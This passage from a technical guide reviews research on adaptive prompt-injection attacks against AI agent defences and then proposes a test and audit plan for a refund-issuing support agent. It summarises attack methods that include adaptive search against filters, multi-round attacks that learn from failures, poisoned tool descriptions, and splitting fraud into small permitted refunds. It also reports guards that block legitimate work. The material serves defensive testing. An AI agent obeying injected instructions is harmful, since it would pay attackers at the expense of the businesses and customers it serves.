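| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed template succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
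|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both stopped every attack that used the fixed template, but the search found attacks that beat each of them. PIGuard was harder to beat, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%. A shop using it would lose much of its agent's useful work for protection that still failed in most scenarios.

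In the tests of the filters, the attacker received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A customer filing tickets would not see that score, but anyone can read it by running their own copy of any of the four filters except Model Armor, which is proprietary.

More than 500 human attackers took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them which defences were present. In the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

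Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat success on a fixed test set as weak evidence, try to break their own defence by hand, because they know it best, and make it easy for outsiders to try to break it too. They consider automated attacks useful, but say that withstanding one doesn't establish that a defence is robust. They also recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

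The last recommendation concerns scoring. One automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string, which did not show whether the defence worked, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Judging each attack by the payment provider's records, as described earlier, would avoid much of this problem.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. But neither study's results necessarily apply to the shop's refund limit. None of the 12 defences in the larger study is a policy engine. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's steps before it reads untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They suggest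 testing such designs on tasks where the agent's steps depend on what it reads.

### What happens after the first attempt

A test that gives the attacker only one try can miss nearly all successful attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, in battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the replies and the scores, while the defender started afresh each round, much as the support agent does with each new ticket. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 battles in total.

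| Rounds allowed | Battles the attacker had won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

After one round, the rate was between 0% and 1% for each defending model. After 15, it was 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and it was still rising. (An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%, which the full paper has since revised.)

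More attempts alone don't explain the rise. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see their earlier ones won none. Filing 15 unrelated tickets is therefore a much weaker test than filing 15 tickets and learning from each.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. In one scenario, which resembles the shop's, the model drafts replies to tickets and must never include a certain referral code. Attackers won 30 of 45 battles there, but none in six other scenarios. The models also had different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, Opus gave away a protected password in 30 of 60 battles and never accepted a forged review score, while Gemini gave away the password in 3 of 60 and accepted the forged score in 26. The support agent's owner can't predict from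 a model's average score how it will handle refund requests.

Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful attacks without letting the attacker revise them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. Testing a new system with old attacks discovered on a different model can therefore make it look much safer than it is. Replaying the attack that prompted a fix is also an unreliable way to confirm the fix, because a third of the replays against the original model failed even though nobody had fixed anything.

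These models had no real tools, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained forbidden text or a forbidden decision. A gateway might have stopped some of the resulting actions. But language models refuse to attempt some attacks that people would try.

The software around the model also made a large difference. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, every team used the same small open model but wrote its own harness. The best defending harness lost 5.7% of its battles, and the worst lost 32.2%.

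### Public competitions and government evaluations

Competitions bring in more attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people tried to make agents break their deployment policies. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Its 41 scenarios included coding and controlling a computer.

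In both contests, about 3% of attempts succeeded. That percentage combines attempts by beginners and experts, and first tries with heavily revised ones, so it doesn't predict how one determined attacker would do. The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran shows how misleading such percentages can be. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have attacked the protected version after practising on the other.

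Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked against Qwen, an open model, but failed against every closed model in the contest. This is further evidence that attacks often don't transfer between models. Gray Swan now repeats its competition instead of relying on one set of results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, the competition ran at the end of 2025 and has run several times in 2026, most recently in August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses. These harnesses are closer to what a shop deploys than a model in a scenario the organisers wrote, but they still won't include the shop's own policy.

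The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reached similar conclusions about method after running experiments on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. It says evaluations need to be adaptive, since a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses. It also recommends reporting results for individual tasks and trying attacks more than once. The center also helped analyse the data from the 2026 competition.

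### Whether rules hold up better

An attacker can reword a ticket until a classifier misjudges it, but rewording won't bring a $900 refund under a $100 limit. To defeat the refund rule, attackers have to find a harmful sequence of permitted actions, bypass the enforcement point, or influence the facts the rule relies on. If a language model writes the rules, they can also try to influence that model.

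Progent, the system described earlier that checks tool calls against symbolic rules, can have this last weakness because the model that writes its policies may widen permissions after reading a tool's results. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) targeted that model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using an attack text that presented the harmful action as a routine step that had already been authorised. They ran the attack on part of AgentDojo, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. The table gives attack success, averaged over three runs.

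| Simulated workplace | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent's developers published an adaptive test of a policy-based monitor before this one, although Toyoda and colleagues call this the only one. In the earlier test, the developers attacked their own policy-writing model and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The newer test is still useful as an independent check on a different model.

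However, this test settles very little, because the researchers wrote only one template with Progent's design in mind and didn't revise it in response to failures. On average it did worse than the standard attack, probably because the politer wording meant to convince the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better. Taking the higher of the two attacks' success rates in each workplace gives a mean of 4.8%, not 2.6%.

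The office results don't show whether a defence works, because the attacks failed there without one. Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they are open about these limits. They say the next attack to try is one that uses only authorised actions. For the support agent, that would be the attacker who collects twelve refunds of $90.

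*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Shi behind Progent) suggests that Progent does worse when the attacker can plant instructions in tool descriptions. A description of one tool can lead the agent to misuse a second tool, even if the agent never calls the first. When the researchers tailored the descriptions to mislead Progent's policy writer, the attack success rate remained relatively high. They were presenting a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for this weakness, but Microsoft's warning about malicious tool servers concerns the same threat.

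The paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, uses language models to judge each tool call before it runs. One check tests whether the call fits the user's task and the steps so far. The other tests whether its arguments, such as a payment recipient, come from the user's request or from earlier results. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again, considering each list separately. The agent can still use the tool, but the descriptions of tools on the other list no longer influence how it does so.

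Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard against PAIR and TAP, two automated attackers that had information about its design. PAIR uses a language model to refine an attack based on the target's responses, and TAP explores several lines of revision and drops the weak ones.

| Attack on GPT-4o mini in AgentDojo | Success without Tool-Guard | Success with Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned descriptions | 10.3% | 0.0% |
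| Descriptions reworded by hand to pass both checks | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| TAP | 13.4% | 0.0% |

This is a better test than a single template because PAIR and TAP revise their attacks, and PAIR succeeded in about two of the 97 tasks. Tool-Guard has an advantage in this test because its checks never read the tool descriptions, so the attacker's text can't address them directly. An attacker who writes a ticket would be in a stronger position, because one of the checks reads earlier tool results, which would include the ticket. A payment recipient planted there might look legitimate. The researchers also ran these attacks only on GPT-4o mini, which they had found to be more resistant than most of the other models. The low success rates without Tool-Guard leave little room to measure its effect.

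The evidence for rules is encouraging but thin. In both studies of Progent, the attackers targeted a model that writes rules. The shop's developer writes its rules and doesn't take instructions from tickets, so those attacks don't apply. But neither study looked for harm an attacker could cause within a fixed set of permitted actions.

### How much effort to allow the attacker

A shop owner might object that no refund fraudster will run 800 queries against a guard model or train a language model to attack it. If only an attacker with unlimited resources can defeat a control, it may be good enough for a shop that sells phone cases.

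Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but there the requirement exceeds what current technology can supply. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't have that kind of security.

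The owner's point still has some merit, because a shop doesn't need cryptographic security against people who want $90. But the attacks in the study often needed few queries. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 to 46 against agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 against agents on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. Someone who can file 50 tickets could make that many attempts in some of these cases, though they would get far less feedback than the search did.

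When testers state the attack budget, most of this disagreement becomes a choice that readers can inspect. For example, "No shell command ran in 20 attacks of 50 tickets each, by testers who knew the policy" describes the result for a specific level of effort. Owners can ask for 500 tickets instead of 50 if they expect more persistent attackers, or accept a weaker test if they expect less persistent ones.

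However, a budget counted in tickets leaves out preparation. An attacker who knows which model and guard the shop uses may be able to set up a copy, revise a text there a thousand times, and file one ticket. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that this would often work if the copy used the same model. The budget should therefore cover rehearsal as well as live attempts. Even then, the budget doesn't show how much effort real attackers will make, or how long an attack will keep requiring that effort. Once someone publishes a working attack, others can use it without the skill or the 800 queries it took to find.

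### A test plan for the support agent

The shop begins by freezing the configuration and building a copy of the system with invented customers and a test account at the payment provider. It then specifies in writing that an attack succeeds if the attacker receives more than $100 without a reviewer's approval, a message reaches an outside address, or a shell command runs. The shop uses records outside the agent's control to decide whether each attack succeeded.

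The first attacks come from a public collection. If one succeeds, the shop has found a weakness with little effort, but if all fail, it has learned almost nothing.

Next, the tester simulates the stronger attacker, who dictates every tool call, by sending calls straight to the gateway, without the model. A script can try many sequences of permitted calls and look for ones that together cause harm, such as small refunds spread across several customer accounts or two refunds submitted at the same moment. The studies of Progent did not include this search.

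The guard model and the reviewers need attacks through tickets, in two stages.

| | Rehearsal on the copy | Scored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester is told | Policy, guard model and threshold, system prompt, tool descriptions, instructions to reviewers | The same |
| What the tester sees after each ticket | Guard's score, agent's tool calls, gateway's decision | Whether a refund arrives |
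| What the tester can change | Text of their own tickets, number of customer accounts | The same |
| Budget | 500 automated attempts per harm, and a week each for two experienced people | 50 tickets per attack, 20 attacks |

The budgets are examples, and the shop should set its own before it sees any results. The testers are told the rules because the shop can't count on keeping the $100 limit secret, and former employees know more than that. If the owner believes secrecy adds protection, a second group of testers who are told nothing can measure how much it adds.

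During rehearsal, the testers also attack the agent with the guard switched off. If they still can't make it request a harmful refund, their attack is too weak to test the guard, as the standard attack was in AgentDojo's simulated office. They should then improve the attack or report that this part of the test was uninformative. Over the same period, the shop runs its ordinary tickets through the copy to measure how much legitimate work the guard blocks.

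In the scored stage, the testers may reuse anything they found in rehearsal and revise it between tickets. The agent starts each ticket without memory of the last, as it does in the real shop. Reviewers don't know which of the day's requests are attacks.

If an attack succeeds, the shop will want to fix the fault and repeat the ticket that exposed it. That ticket belongs in the shop's regular tests, but blocking it the second time is weak evidence that the fix works, because the attacker hasn't had a chance to adapt. The testers should get the new rules and a fresh budget for a second round. If the shop can't afford one, it should publish the result for the old configuration and state that nobody has attacked the new one.

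## What a measured attack success rate proves

If none of the 20 scored attacks succeeds, the shop's owner will want to report an attack success rate of 0%. Microsoft's toolkit also has a published rate of 0%. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* (April 2026) describes an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, in which an agent that had only written instructions to follow the policy broke it 26.67% of the time. PolicyLayer, which sells the same type of enforcement as the toolkit, reports in *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement* that the rate was 0% when the toolkit enforced the policy. It says this "should end the argument" about whether such enforcement is worth its engineering cost.

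### Where the toolkit's zero comes from

The documentation of *Agent Control Plane*, an open-source package by Imran Siddique, describes the test most fully. Siddique is on the toolkit's team and wrote *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026) about the toolkit. The package's figures match Microsoft's, so both probably describe the same test. It used 45 adversarial prompts in three groups of 15: direct requests for forbidden actions, attempts to override the agent's instructions, and social engineering. The control blocked all 45 and allowed all 15 valid requests. The prompts are a fixed, published set, and neither Microsoft nor Siddique mentions an attacker who revised a prompt after it failed.

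Accounts differ even on the number of prompts. Siddique's post *The Agent Control Plane* gives 50 adversarial prompts and a failure rate of 26.7%, but no whole number of failures out of 50 gives that rate. Twelve failures out of 45 rounds to 26.7%, so 45 is more likely to be right.

It is also unclear how many forbidden calls the control received. The agent without enforcement broke the policy on only 12 prompts. If the control received that agent's tool calls, it may have had about 12 forbidden calls to stop rather than 45. If the test instead turned every prompt into a forbidden call, the control did receive 45, but then the 26.67% and the 0% come from different tests. HOL's *How the AI Coding Agent Runtime Security Benchmark Works* describes a benchmark that avoids this ambiguity by counting each of its 46 protection cases as a pass only if a real model attempts the action and HOL's product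 stops it.

We should expect a rule engine to show a zero attack success rate in such a test. Siddique explains that the control doesn't interpret the prompt and only checks whether the agent has permission for the action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three benchmarks. Without rule-based guardrails, 20% to 78% of runs broke requirements that such rules can enforce, while adding the guardrails made these violations impossible by construction. The informative figure is the rate without guardrails, because it shows how often agents attempt what the rules forbid.

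The zero is also a count of policy violations, not harm. If an attacker obtained twelve $90 refunds under a policy that allows each one, this kind of test would record no violations.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ attacks fail is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

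$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A control with a success rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. (This is not quite the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on what we believed before the test.)

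| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound | Where the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | Valid requests in the toolkit's test, none blocked |
| 20 | 13.9% | The shop's scored attacks |
| 30 | 9.5% | Illustration |
| 45 | 6.4% | Adversarial prompts in the toolkit's test |
| 60 | 4.9% | Illustration |
| 299 | 1.0% | Fewest trials that support a bound of 1% |

The shop's owner claimed earlier that an attacker with 50 tickets gets a shell command to run in at most 1 of 100 attacks. Twenty failed attacks are too few to support that claim. The shop would need 299, or 14,950 tickets, far more than it could ask two experienced testers to write. Removing the shell tool would give better evidence, so the shop should spend its testing budget on the guard model and the reviewers, where it has no similar alternative to testing.

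The 6.4% bound also applies only to attacks like the toolkit's 45 prompts, because those prompts aren't a random sample of what attackers will send.

A deterministic rule that denied a call once will deny it again while the policy and session history stay the same, so repeating the same inputs adds little evidence. If a tester sent the same 45 calls to a policy engine 100 times each, the formula would give a bound below 0.1% for 4,500 trials, but the tester would still have evidence about only 45 inputs. The uncertainty is about untested inputs, which is why a solver that covers every possible address is so useful. Repeating a whole ticket is more informative because the model may propose a different tool call each time.

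### Repeated attempts and misleading averages

An attack that seldom works can still be dangerous if the attacker can try it often. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. For the toolkit, 45 trials without a successful attack put the upper bound on the success rate at 6.4% per try. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. The 45 trials alone can't rule this out, though they don't show that the toolkit is this easy to defeat.

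Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose an attacker can choose among 100 kinds of ticket, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who keeps filing one of the 99 will never succeed, but one who tries each kind once will succeed within 100 attempts.

Attackers succeed more often when they can learn from failed attempts. In the battles between language models described earlier, attackers had won 0.3% after one round. At that rate, independent attempts would have won between 4% and 5% of battles after 15 rounds. The attackers actually won 11.4%, because they could see what had failed.

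Human attackers also get past defences that stop most single attempts. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, appears to describe the month-long contest that Zou and colleagues analysed. The speaker reports one policy violation in 25 chats, yet the attackers eventually broke every agent. Attacks that worked on one agent also worked on another 15% to 50% of the time.

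Similar test cases cause the opposite problem, because they can provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the 15 prompts in each of the toolkit's three groups were so alike that a control would stop all or none of them, the test would amount to three trials. Three trials with no successful attacks give an upper bound of 63% on the attack success rate. The real prompts are surely more varied than that, but the test amounts to at most 45 trials.

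An overall average can also hide a scenario in which the control always fails. Suppose the shop ran 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and the attacks succeeded every time in one scenario and never in the others. The overall attack success rate would be 5%, but an attacker who found the weak scenario would always succeed. The shop should report each scenario separately and focus on the worst.

In a small test, the worst scenario may look worst only by chance. Suppose all 20 scenarios have a true attack success rate of 5% and the shop makes five attempts at each. There is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one scenario will show two or more successes, a measured rate of at least 40%. Fresh attempts at that scenario would show whether the high rate is real.

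### PolicyGuard's injection test

When a few attacks succeed, the measured success rate needs a two-sided confidence interval. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a guard that reads the whole conversation before each tool call that would change something. It checks the call against the written policy and either passes it or blocks it with advice on what the agent should do next. In the paper's prompt-injection test, 2 of 96 state-changing calls got through with PolicyGuard, compared with 11 of 96 for the baseline.

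Wilson's formula is a standard way to calculate an interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Arrangement | Calls that got through | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 of 96 | 11.5% | 6.5% to 19.4% |
| PolicyGuard | 2 of 96 | 2.1% | 0.6% to 7.3% |

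Although the intervals overlap slightly, a gap at least this large would occur in about 2% of such tests if both arrangements had the same true rate. PolicyGuard probably did reduce the number of calls, but we can't tell whether it cut them by half or by nine-tenths.

These calculations assume 96 independent trials, which may be too generous. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times, and their benchmark has 24 airline tasks that the agent should refuse, so the 96 trials may be four runs of each. In their main experiment, failures in such a design clustered by task. A version of the guard that was given only the raw policy refused correctly in 92 of 96 runs. It refused all four times on 22 of the 24 tasks, so all four failures came from the other two. If the failures had been spread at random, they should have affected about four tasks.

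Kang and colleagues also found that neither of the two remaining calls followed the injected instruction. The attacker's success rate was therefore 0 of 96, with an upper bound of 3.1%, while the rate of unwanted calls, whatever their cause, was 2.1%. To compare the guard with the baseline on injection alone, a reader would also need to know how many of the baseline's 11 calls followed the instruction.

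### Mistakes by the grader

Automated graders are cheap enough to judge whether each of thousands of attacks succeeded, but they make mistakes. In *How Agents Fail*, a developer describes a detector for leaked credentials whose first version had a 93% false positive rate. It raised an alarm whenever the agent read a file containing secrets, although reading the file was part of the task. The developer fixed this by checking only the output of shell commands and the text the agent wrote to files.

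Suppose a grader recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures. When the true rate is $p$, the grader will on average report

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a grader with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$ will report about 29 successes, nearly three times the true number, and only nine of them will be real. When real successes are this rare, even a small false positive rate can produce most of the reported ones.

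Missed successes are more dangerous because they can produce a false zero. If a grader recognises only 80% of successes, recording none in 45 attacks supports an upper bound of about 8% on the success rate, instead of 6.4%. The tester should have people check some of the runs that the grader marked as failed attacks, since checking only the reported successes cannot reveal the ones it missed.

### Security that comes from doing nothing

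A control can also achieve a low attack success rate by stopping legitimate work, so ranking controls by refusals alone can favor one that makes the agent useless. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from their guard, correct refusals with GPT 5.4 rose from 95.8% to 99.0% of runs. But the agent completed none of its 104 runs on legitimate tasks, compared with 26% when the guard could read the conversation.

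ToolGuard, a rival system that uses code to check the arguments of tool calls, has a milder form of the same problem. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and count only tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four runs.

| Arrangement | Tasks to refuse | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 23 of 24 | 13 of 26 |
| ToolGuard | 24 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 of 24 | 15 of 26 |

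ToolGuard gained one correct refusal and lost eight legitimate tasks. PolicyGuard did better on both measures, but the differences from the prompt-only agent are small, and PolicyGuard's developers made the comparison. Rules don't always reduce task completion. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, agents completed at least as many tasks with rule-based guardrails as without them, though several of the gains could be chance.

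An agent can appear safe without any control if it is bad at its job. A support agent that can't work out how to use the refund tool will never pay a fraudster. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) makes this point about data leaks and recommends measuring capability and safety separately. The shop therefore needs to measure the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the controls off as well as on.

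The evaluation should also count false blocks separately from failed tasks. An agent may recover from a false block by asking the customer for more information, so the task succeeds but takes longer. It may also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the control.

False blocks matter more in real use than in most benchmarks because attacks are a much smaller share of real calls. *Governed MCP* reports a test of a gateway on 37 dangerous and 64 benign tool calls. The gateway caught 30 of the dangerous calls (81%) and wrongly blocked 9 of the benign ones (14%). In that test, 30 of the 39 blocked calls were dangerous, so a block was usually right.

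Now suppose the support agent makes 10,000 tool calls a week, of which 10 are malicious, and its gateway has the same error rates.

| | Malicious calls | Legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | 1,405 |
| Allowed | 2 | 8,585 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

Only about 0.6% of the blocked calls are malicious. If the shop sends every blocked call to a person, reviewers will see more than 170 legitimate calls for each attack, and they may start approving everything. For half of the blocked calls to be malicious, the gateway could block only about 8 in 10,000 legitimate calls.

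Small tests can't establish a rate that low. The toolkit's test recorded no false blocks in 15 valid requests, but that result is also consistent with a false-block rate as high as 18.1%. At that rate, the shop would have about 1,800 false blocks a week.

### What a result has to state

A reader needs more than a percentage to interpret a result. Here is a minimum report for the support agent, with invented results.

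| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Named versions of the model, harness, policy and guard, with every control enforcing |
| Attacker | Knew the rules, rehearsed for a week, then had 50 tickets per attack and saw only whether a refund arrived |
| Definition of success | More than $100 paid without approval, according to the payment provider |
| Result | 1 of 20 attacks succeeded, 95% interval 0.9% to 23.6% |
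| Attacks that tested the controls | The agent proposed a harmful action in 17 of the 20 |
| Same attacks with the controls off | 13 of 20 succeeded |
| Source of the attacks | Two testers, ten attacks each, with some reuse of earlier texts |
| Worst scenario | Small refunds spread over several accounts: 1 of 4 |
| Grading | A person checked all 20 attacks against the payment records |
| Legitimate tickets completed | 930 of 1,000, compared with 950 with the controls off |
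| False blocks | 28 of the 1,000 tickets |

The interval treats the 20 attacks as independent. Because the testers reused some texts, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

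## How an independent audit of the controls could be carried out

The shop could complete that minimum report by itself. An insurer or a business customer would then have to trust that the shop tested the system it runs and left out no unfavorable results. An independent auditor can check both if the shop provides the right evidence.

The programme below is proposed here for the support agent and is not a published standard. It combines research on agents with methods that auditors already use, such as reconciling records and drawing samples, and with the security testers' practice of agreeing on targets and stop conditions. The last column shows where each part comes from.

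| Step | Evidence requested | Test | What counts as failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the claim and boundary | Written claim, threat model, excluded systems | Ask what observation would refute each part | No checkable harm, attacker or budget | Scoping is established; this form of claim is synthesis |
| 2. List agents, tools, credentials and routes to effects | Shop's inventory, providers' lists of active accounts | Compare the two | A live tool or credential missing from the inventory | Inventories are established; routes come from research |
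| 3. Record versions and settings | Exported settings, history of changes | Compare what is running with what the owner approved | An unexplained difference or a gap in the history | Established |
| 4. Confirm known denials | Policy and expected decisions | Send one harmless forbidden call per rule through the deployed system | The action takes effect, or the log has no denial | Established |
| 5. Measure coverage | Records from outside the control | Script actions along every route | An unchecked action that can move money, expose data or run code | Research method |
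| 6. Analyse the policy | Rules, and requirements in plain words | Solver queries, deliberate faults | A realistic call that the rules allow and a requirement forbids | Research and software engineering |
| 7. Commission adaptive attacks | Copy of the system, rules, guard settings | Attack within a declared budget | More harm than the claim allows; inconclusive if the attacks never exercised the controls | Hired attackers are established; this scoring is synthesis |
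| 8. Compare logs with independent records | Gateway log, payment, mail and kernel records | Match entries in both directions | An effect with no decision, or a denial with an effect | Established |
| 9. Examine human approvals | Requests, what reviewers saw, decisions, workload | Random sample, planted false claims | More improper approvals than the limit set beforehand | Sampling is established; planted claims are synthesis |
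| 10. Report | Findings and the shop's replies | A second auditor retraces some conclusions | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Established |

The shop will be tempted to limit the audit to what it has already tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and much of it applies to a shop. It recommends that auditors choose their own measures and be free to widen the scope in response to what they find, because a company can satisfy a narrow scope while leaving serious risks unexamined. It also recommends recording the questions and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results. For instance, the shop's auditor would define an improper refund before opening the payment records.

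Credentials are easy to leave off an inventory. Microsoft warns on its limitations page that its toolkit doesn't track which keys and tokens an agent holds, and doesn't revoke them between tasks within a session. If the support agent receives a mail-server token for one ticket, it still holds that token when it reads a malicious ticket later in the same session. The auditor should ask the mail, payment and cloud providers which credentials are active instead of relying on the shop's list.

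The inventory should also record how each agent identifies itself to the control. When Microsoft wrote that page, the toolkit gave agents identifiers with one prefix in Python and another in TypeScript, so a rule that matched the first prefix didn't apply to agents with the second.

A product name and version number may not be enough to identify the software tested. In each guardscope run, Toyoda and colleagues record a digest (a hash of the exact software) for the harness, control, workload and sensor, so that someone else can repeat the run with identical parts. The auditor can do the same for the shop's policy files, prompts and tool descriptions. A hosted model usually has no digest that a customer can see, so the auditor has to record the provider's version name and the date instead.

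The auditor has to test the known denials on the deployed system, since a copy may have a different setting, such as log-only mode. The auditor can limit the risk by choosing forbidden actions that would do no damage if they went through: an unapproved $101 refund on an order the auditor placed, a message to an outside mailbox the auditor owns, and a shell command that prints one word. Microsoft's toolkit has a command that lists the loaded policies and flags permissive defaults. This is a good first check, but it only examines the configuration and can't show that a refund didn't go out.

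The auditor can use the methods described earlier for coverage, policy analysis and adaptive attacks. Rerunning a sample of the organization's own tests can show with little effort whether it described them accurately. The auditor's attacks, however, should be new. OpenAI asks evaluators who test safeguards to report the configuration they tested, how they elicited the strongest attack, the harness they used, and the budget or effort they allowed.

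### Whether a control was well designed and whether it worked

Auditors assess separately whether a control would prevent the harm if it worked as described (design effectiveness) and whether it did work that way over a stated period (operating effectiveness).

The support agent's first refund rule operated exactly as written, but it was badly designed and let through twelve refunds of $90. The repaired rule could be well designed and still fail in operation. Suppose a software update put the gateway into log-only mode for nine days in August, until another update reversed the change. An auditor who tested the rule in September would find nothing wrong. Only the settings history or the records from August would show the gap.

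For an automated rule, auditors commonly test each kind of decision once or a few times, then check that nobody changed the rule during the audit period. This is reasonable for a Cedar policy, which gives the same answer to the same request, but the check requires a change history that the people who change the settings can't edit. For reviewers, or a guard model that samples its answers, the auditor needs a sample of decisions from the whole period, because one correct decision is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

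### Sampling the approvals

Suppose the shop paid 2,400 refunds above $100 in six months, all of which should have had a reviewer's approval. The auditor takes the list of refunds from the payment provider, because a refund that skipped the queue wouldn't appear in the approval log. The auditor then examines 59 refunds chosen at random from the list.

An approval is improper if the reviewer had no authority to give it, if it came after the payment, if the shop paid a different amount from the one approved, or if the shop's records at the time contradicted the customer's story. If none of the 59 approvals is improper, the bound formula given earlier gives a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the improper share.

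With a 5% limit, as many as 120 of the 2,400 refunds could still be wrong. To lower the limit to 1%, or 24 refunds, the auditor would have to examine 299 refunds and find nothing wrong.

If one of the 59 approvals is improper, the upper limit on the rate of improper approvals rises to about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to allow one error and still claim a 5% limit has to decide that beforehand and draw 93 approvals. Drawing 34 more only after finding an error in the first 59 gives the shop two chances to pass, and a shop with a true rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time.

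Random samples are also poor at finding rare fraud. If attackers got 10 of the 2,400 refunds, a sample of 59 would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore also check suspicious refunds, such as the largest ones, those that a reviewer approved within a few seconds, and groups of refunds to accounts that share a payment card. The auditor should leave refunds selected this way out of the 5% calculation, which is valid only for a random sample.

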